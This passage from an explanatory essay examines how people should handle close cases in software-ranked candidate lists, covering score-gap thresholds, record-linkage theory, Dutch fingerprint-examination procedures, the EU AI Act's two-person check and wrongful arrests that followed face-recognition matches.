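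Another objection is that if software can find the deciding detail, it could use that detail to improve the ranking, and nobody would need the highlights. Kim and colleagues suggest trying this. It makes sense for details in the text, and a better ranking would leave fewer close cases for people to resolve. But an editor who knows that a reviewer has changed fields can combine that knowledge with a highlighted sentence much more easily than with a score.

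The most practical worry is that highlights will sometimes miss the detail that matters and draw attention to ones that don't. People are right 46.6% of the time without highlights. Suppose they are right 70% of the time when the deciding sentence is highlighted and 36% of the time when it isn't. The 70% is a guess, and the 36% is about how the SHAP and BERTSum groups did overall. The highlights would have to include the deciding sentence in about 31% of close cases to match the accuracy without them, because 0.31 × 70 + 0.69 × 36 ≈ 46.6. A journal could measure its own figures by testing a few editors on past papers with and without the highlights.

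## Separate procedures for close cases

Highlighting helped people on the hard questions, but on the easy ones nobody could do better than choosing the top-ranked article. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest judging a question's difficulty before deciding whether to add information. Reading every candidate to estimate this would save no time, but a matching model's scores offer a faster way. The rule would be to accept the top-ranked candidate if its score exceeds the second's by at least a threshold, τ (tau), and otherwise to send the case to a person for closer study.

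If τ were 0.05 and reviewer A led reviewer B by 0.01, the journal would send the paper to an editor. If A led by 0.11, the journal would invite A without further study.

### Setting the threshold

Closer study is worthwhile when the errors it prevents cost more than the staff time it takes. For cases with a score gap of g, let p(g) be the share in which the top-ranked candidate is right, and q(g) the share in which a person chooses correctly after studying the case. If a wrong choice costs L and studying a case costs c, studying pays when:

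q(g) − p(g) > c / L

Say that studying a case takes an editor 20 minutes, and that a journal thinks a poor match wastes 5 hours of people's time. Then c/L is 1/15, and studying has to raise accuracy by at least 6.7 percentage points. The journal's past cases might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Score gap | Top-ranked candidate right | Right after closer study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
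| Below 0.02 | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| Above 0.10 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The gain is large enough in the first two rows, so τ should be 0.05. If a poor match wasted 50 hours, the required gain would be 0.67 points, and editors should study every case. If it wasted 2 hours, the required gain would be 16.7 points, and editors should always take the top-ranked candidate.

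A journal can also set the threshold τ directly from the staff time available. If editors can study only a fifth of the papers, the journal can sort its past papers by score gap and set τ at the value that a fifth of them fall below.

Most organisations don't have the records to fill in such a table. Once the rule is running, nobody studies the cases with wide gaps or learns how often the top-ranked candidate was wrong in them. A journal's editors would need to study a random sample of cases with every size of gap, and repeat this whenever the journal changed its matching model. Even 100 cases in each row would rarely be enough to justify choosing a τ of 0.05 over 0.06.

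### Three zones in record linkage

Statisticians have long used a similar rule to decide whether two records, such as a census form and a hospital record, describe the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set it out in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Under their rule, pairs of records with strong evidence of a match become links, pairs with strong evidence against one become non-links, and clerks examine the rest by hand, which is called clerical review.

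Each field in the records adds to the evidence. Let m be the chance that a field agrees when two records describe the same person, and u the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. The field's weight is then:

- log₂(m / u) if the field agrees
- log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)) if it disagrees

For example, surnames might agree in 90% of true matches and 1% of other pairs, which gives weights of 6.5 for agreement and −3.3 for disagreement. Birth months might agree in 95% of true matches and a twelfth of other pairs, for weights of 3.5 and −4.2. With cut-offs at 8 and 0, the four possible pairs fall into these zones:

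| Surname | Birth month | Total weight | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 10.0 | Link |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 2.3 | Clerical review |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 0.2 | Clerical review |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | −7.5 | Non-link |

A clerk might find that the pair in the third row is one woman who changed her name when she married.

Fellegi and Sunter set the two cut-offs from the rates of false links and false non-links they could accept. They proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for the clerks. The proof assumes m and u are known, and adding up the weights assumes the fields agree or disagree independently.

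A threshold τ on the score gap works much the same way. In the noise model, the odds that the first candidate is right rather than the second are exp(δ × gap / σ²) to 1. With the earlier invented value of 20 for δ/σ², a gap of 0.05 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 0.15 means odds of 20 to 1. The choice of τ therefore determines how strong the odds must be before anyone skips the closer study.

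But the gap rule has no non-link zone, so it always returns somebody. That may be acceptable for a journal with thousands of reviewers, but a face search needs a way to return nobody, because the person in the photograph may not be in the database. A fuller rule would reject the whole list if the top score is below a minimum, accept the top-ranked candidate only if it has a high score and a lead of at least τ, and send every other case to a person.

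### What perfect sorting would gain

Kim and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much such a rule could achieve if it sorted every case correctly. Someone who always picks the model's top candidate gets all 4 easy questions right and a third of the 12 hard ones, or 8 out of 16. If the hard questions went instead to people with Semantic highlights, who were right 58.6% of the time, the total would be 4 + 12 × 0.586, or about 11 out of 16.

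Real work probably has a larger share of easy cases, which changes the totals a great deal:

| Share of easy cases | Always take the top-ranked candidate | People study the hard cases, no highlights | People study the hard cases with Semantic highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the experiment) | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

A special procedure for hard cases could be useful even to a journal whose matching model was right 93.3% of the time. The model is wrong on two-thirds of the hard cases in every row of the first column. In 1,000 cases, of which 900 are easy, someone who always follows the model makes 67 mistakes, all of them on the 100 hard cases. Having people study those 100 with highlights would raise overall accuracy by only 2.6 points, but it would cut the number of mistakes to 41.

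Sorting also saves time. At the Semantic group's speed, studying the 100 hard cases would take about 55 minutes. Studying all 1,000 would take more than seven and a half hours and would slightly lower accuracy on the easy cases.

These figures assume that people who see only hard cases do as well as people who see a mixture. They might do better because they know each case needs care, or worse because a day of only near ties is tiring.

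### Wide gaps in the wrong direction

A rule based on the score gap won't sort perfectly, because noise can push a wrong candidate far into the lead. The noise model shows how often this happens with two candidates, a σ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.05:

| True advantage of the right candidate (δ) | Rule accepts the right one | Rule sends the case to a person | Rule accepts the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
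| 0.10 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| 0.025 | 36% | 49% | 14% |

When the two candidates differ little in fit, the rule sends only about half of the cases to a person, and more than a quarter of the matches it accepts are wrong. Raising τ to 0.10 would cut wrong acceptances in the bottom row from 14% to 4% of cases, but people would then have to review 82% of those cases.

Some errors, such as matching a person's twin in a face search, pass any reasonable threshold. Similarly, a reviewer who left the field five years ago may have a publication list that fits a paper perfectly and score 0.20 higher than the next candidate.

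An organisation can find such errors only by checking some of the cases the rule accepts. If a journal checked a random 45 of 900 accepted cases and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Random checks can reveal a rule that fails often, but a small number of them can't show that a rule is safe.

### Recording a judgement first

A person who studies a close case may still give the ranking too much weight. One remedy is to have people write down what they see in the query before they look at any candidate. The Dutch national police do this with fingerprints, as Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe. (AFIS, an automated fingerprint identification system, is the software that searches the database.) The process divides the work among several examiners:

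1. One examiner starts the search but doesn't look at the results.
2. Another looks through the candidate list for a possible match.
3. If there is one, two more examiners each study the mark from the crime scene without seeing the candidate's print. They colour its features green, yellow or red to record high, moderate or low confidence, and then lock their analysis.
4. The software now shows them the candidate's print. If it leads them to notice another feature in the mark, they have to colour that one blue.
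5. If the two examiners disagree, three others can study the mark independently and then discuss it. If these three can't agree either, the most cautious opinion stands.

Marking features in blue guards against reading the suspect's print into the mark, as the FBI's examiners did in the Mayfield case. A colleague who finds that an identification depends mostly on blue features has good reason to doubt it.

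The Dutch police also withhold information unrelated to the prints. Examiners don't see candidates' names, and they don't work on cases from their own region. Stewart and Kukucka cite an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They also cite evidence that such information has more influence when the prints are difficult to judge, so withholding it probably matters most in close cases.

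Gibb and Riemen don't report error rates from before and after the police adopted this process, and Riemen manages the system. Their article therefore shows that the process is practical, but not how much it helps. The ranking could still influence the examiner in the second step, who sees the scores and could pass over a true match far down the list. As a partial safeguard, when that examiner finds nothing, the mark can go through further searches, including one by another examiner.

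An editor could use the same idea with little effort by writing down what the paper needs, such as "someone who can check the convergence proof", before opening the list of reviewers. The editor could then judge the top-ranked reviewer against that description, and would be less likely to decide afterwards that whatever this reviewer knows is what the paper needs.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

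A more drastic step is to remove the scores and put the candidates in random order, so that people can't favour a candidate because it was ranked first. Stewart and Kukucka write that some examiners have advocated this, and cite Gibb and Riemen. But Gibb and Riemen's article only describes it as a strategy that the Dutch police were considering, and calls for further research on how it would affect examiners' work.

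The existing evidence doesn't settle whether shuffling candidate lists or hiding scores would help. Dror and Wertheim shuffled some lists, with mixed results, but their examiners presumably expected the usual order. If those examiners trusted the first print too much, shuffling would have pointed them to the wrong one. Examiners in a laboratory that openly shuffled every list would know that the order meant nothing. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, randomly assigned scores changed how similar people said the faces looked but not which face they chose, so hiding scores might change fewer decisions than its supporters hope.

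Shuffling also does nothing about the resemblance itself, which misled White and colleagues' passport officers even though their lists were shuffled.

The main cost is the loss of useful information. Most true matches in a fingerprint search come first on the list, according to Dror and Wertheim. If 95% of them do, and the rest are spread evenly over the other places in a list of 20, an examiner who works down the list reaches the match after 1.5 comparisons on average. In a shuffled list, it takes 10.5. (An examiner who has to compare all 20 prints anyway loses no time.)

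When scores are close, the ranking contains less information, but it usually still contains some. In the Yarmouk example, a reader who finds no deciding detail and has to guess will be right 45% of the time using the ranking and 33% of the time without it.

This suggests showing the ranking from the start when one candidate has a wide lead, and hiding it at first when the scores are close. In close cases, the person would study the candidates in shuffled order, record a choice and how sure they are, and then see the scores. Someone who was guessing could switch to the top-ranked candidate, but someone who had found the rivers in the Calbuco article would have no reason to. This procedure takes longer, and people may defend their first choice just because they have written it down.

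### What a second check adds

A second examiner helps most if their mistakes are independent of the first examiner's. In Koehler and Liu's study, one pair of prints misled 28.1% of agencies. If two agencies made independent mistakes on that pair, both would be wrong only about 8% of the time (0.281 × 0.281).

The true figure is probably higher, because the same resemblance can mislead both examiners, as it misled all four in the Mayfield case. The Dutch police hide the first examiner's conclusion from the second, which prevents deference to a senior colleague but doesn't make similar fingerprints easier to tell apart.

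Requiring two people to agree also means missing more true matches. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study in which examiners wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time and missed a true one 7.5% of the time, and they report similar rates in the Dutch police's work. If two examiners with that miss rate must both confirm a match, and their mistakes are independent, they will fail to confirm about 14% of true matches (1 − 0.925²). The option to bring in three more examiners after a disagreement should recover some of these.

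### The two-person rule in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires a second check on remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown person's face. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, an organisation may not act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

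The paragraph has no rule on whether the second person may know what the first one concluded. Two officers who look at the same top-ranked face one after the other might meet its requirement, although this check would be much weaker than the Dutch procedure for fingerprints.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Someone can lose their freedom because of a wrong match in these fields, and how much protection people get will depend heavily on national law.

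The rule is also not in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the rule's starting date as 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems meant for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

Another provision, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, will require police who search recorded images for a particular suspect to request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. It makes an exception for the initial identification of a potential suspect, which is the kind of search that led to the arrests described below. On searches of live video, the European Commission's *Recital 35* states that nobody should take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because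 of the system's output. (Recitals explain the law but aren't binding in themselves.)

### When a lead becomes an arrest

In the United States, many police rules treat a face match as a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, has such a policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case hasn't gone to trial.

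The arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida shows how a lead can turn into an arrest even when police look for further evidence. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), a police officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A face search with this picture returned Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, with a score of 93%.

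News reports on the case don't give the other candidates' scores, so it isn't clear whether Dillon had a wide lead. Even a wide lead might not have mattered. If the real suspect isn't in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong, a point made in the lawsuit, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). A wide lead would then show only that Dillon looked more like the suspect than the other candidates did.

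Police obtained a warrant after a restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup. The lineup largely repeated the search, so it provided little independent confirmation. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the employee then had to say which photograph resembled that man.

Such a lineup can add little evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from six photographs 70% of the time. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the other five do has a one-in-six chance of being picked, so a pick raises the odds of guilt by a factor of about four. But if a face search chose an innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 60% of the time. A pick would then raise the odds of guilt by a factor of only about 1.2.

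Detroit police had made the same mistake in the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind. A face search matched a blurry image of a shoplifter to the photo on Robert Williams's expired driving licence, and a detective then put the licence photo in a six-person lineup, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the suspect's face. In Dillon's case, the police had such evidence but didn't follow it up. The restaurant's manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer, and licence plate readers hadn't recorded Dillon's cars anywhere near the town. The suspect had also collected an order placed in advance, so the restaurant's records might have identified him. Deputies still arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that Dillon had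 been at work on the day of the incident.

Two police departments in North Dakota responded differently to the same match, which comes close to a direct comparison. In 2025, someone used false identity documents to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, and a face search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo's police obtained a warrant, but West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Lipps's lawsuit.

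Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges. She lived about 1,200 miles from the banks, and no witness at any of them had identified her, according to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She also has a neck tattoo, and the woman in the bank's footage did not have one.
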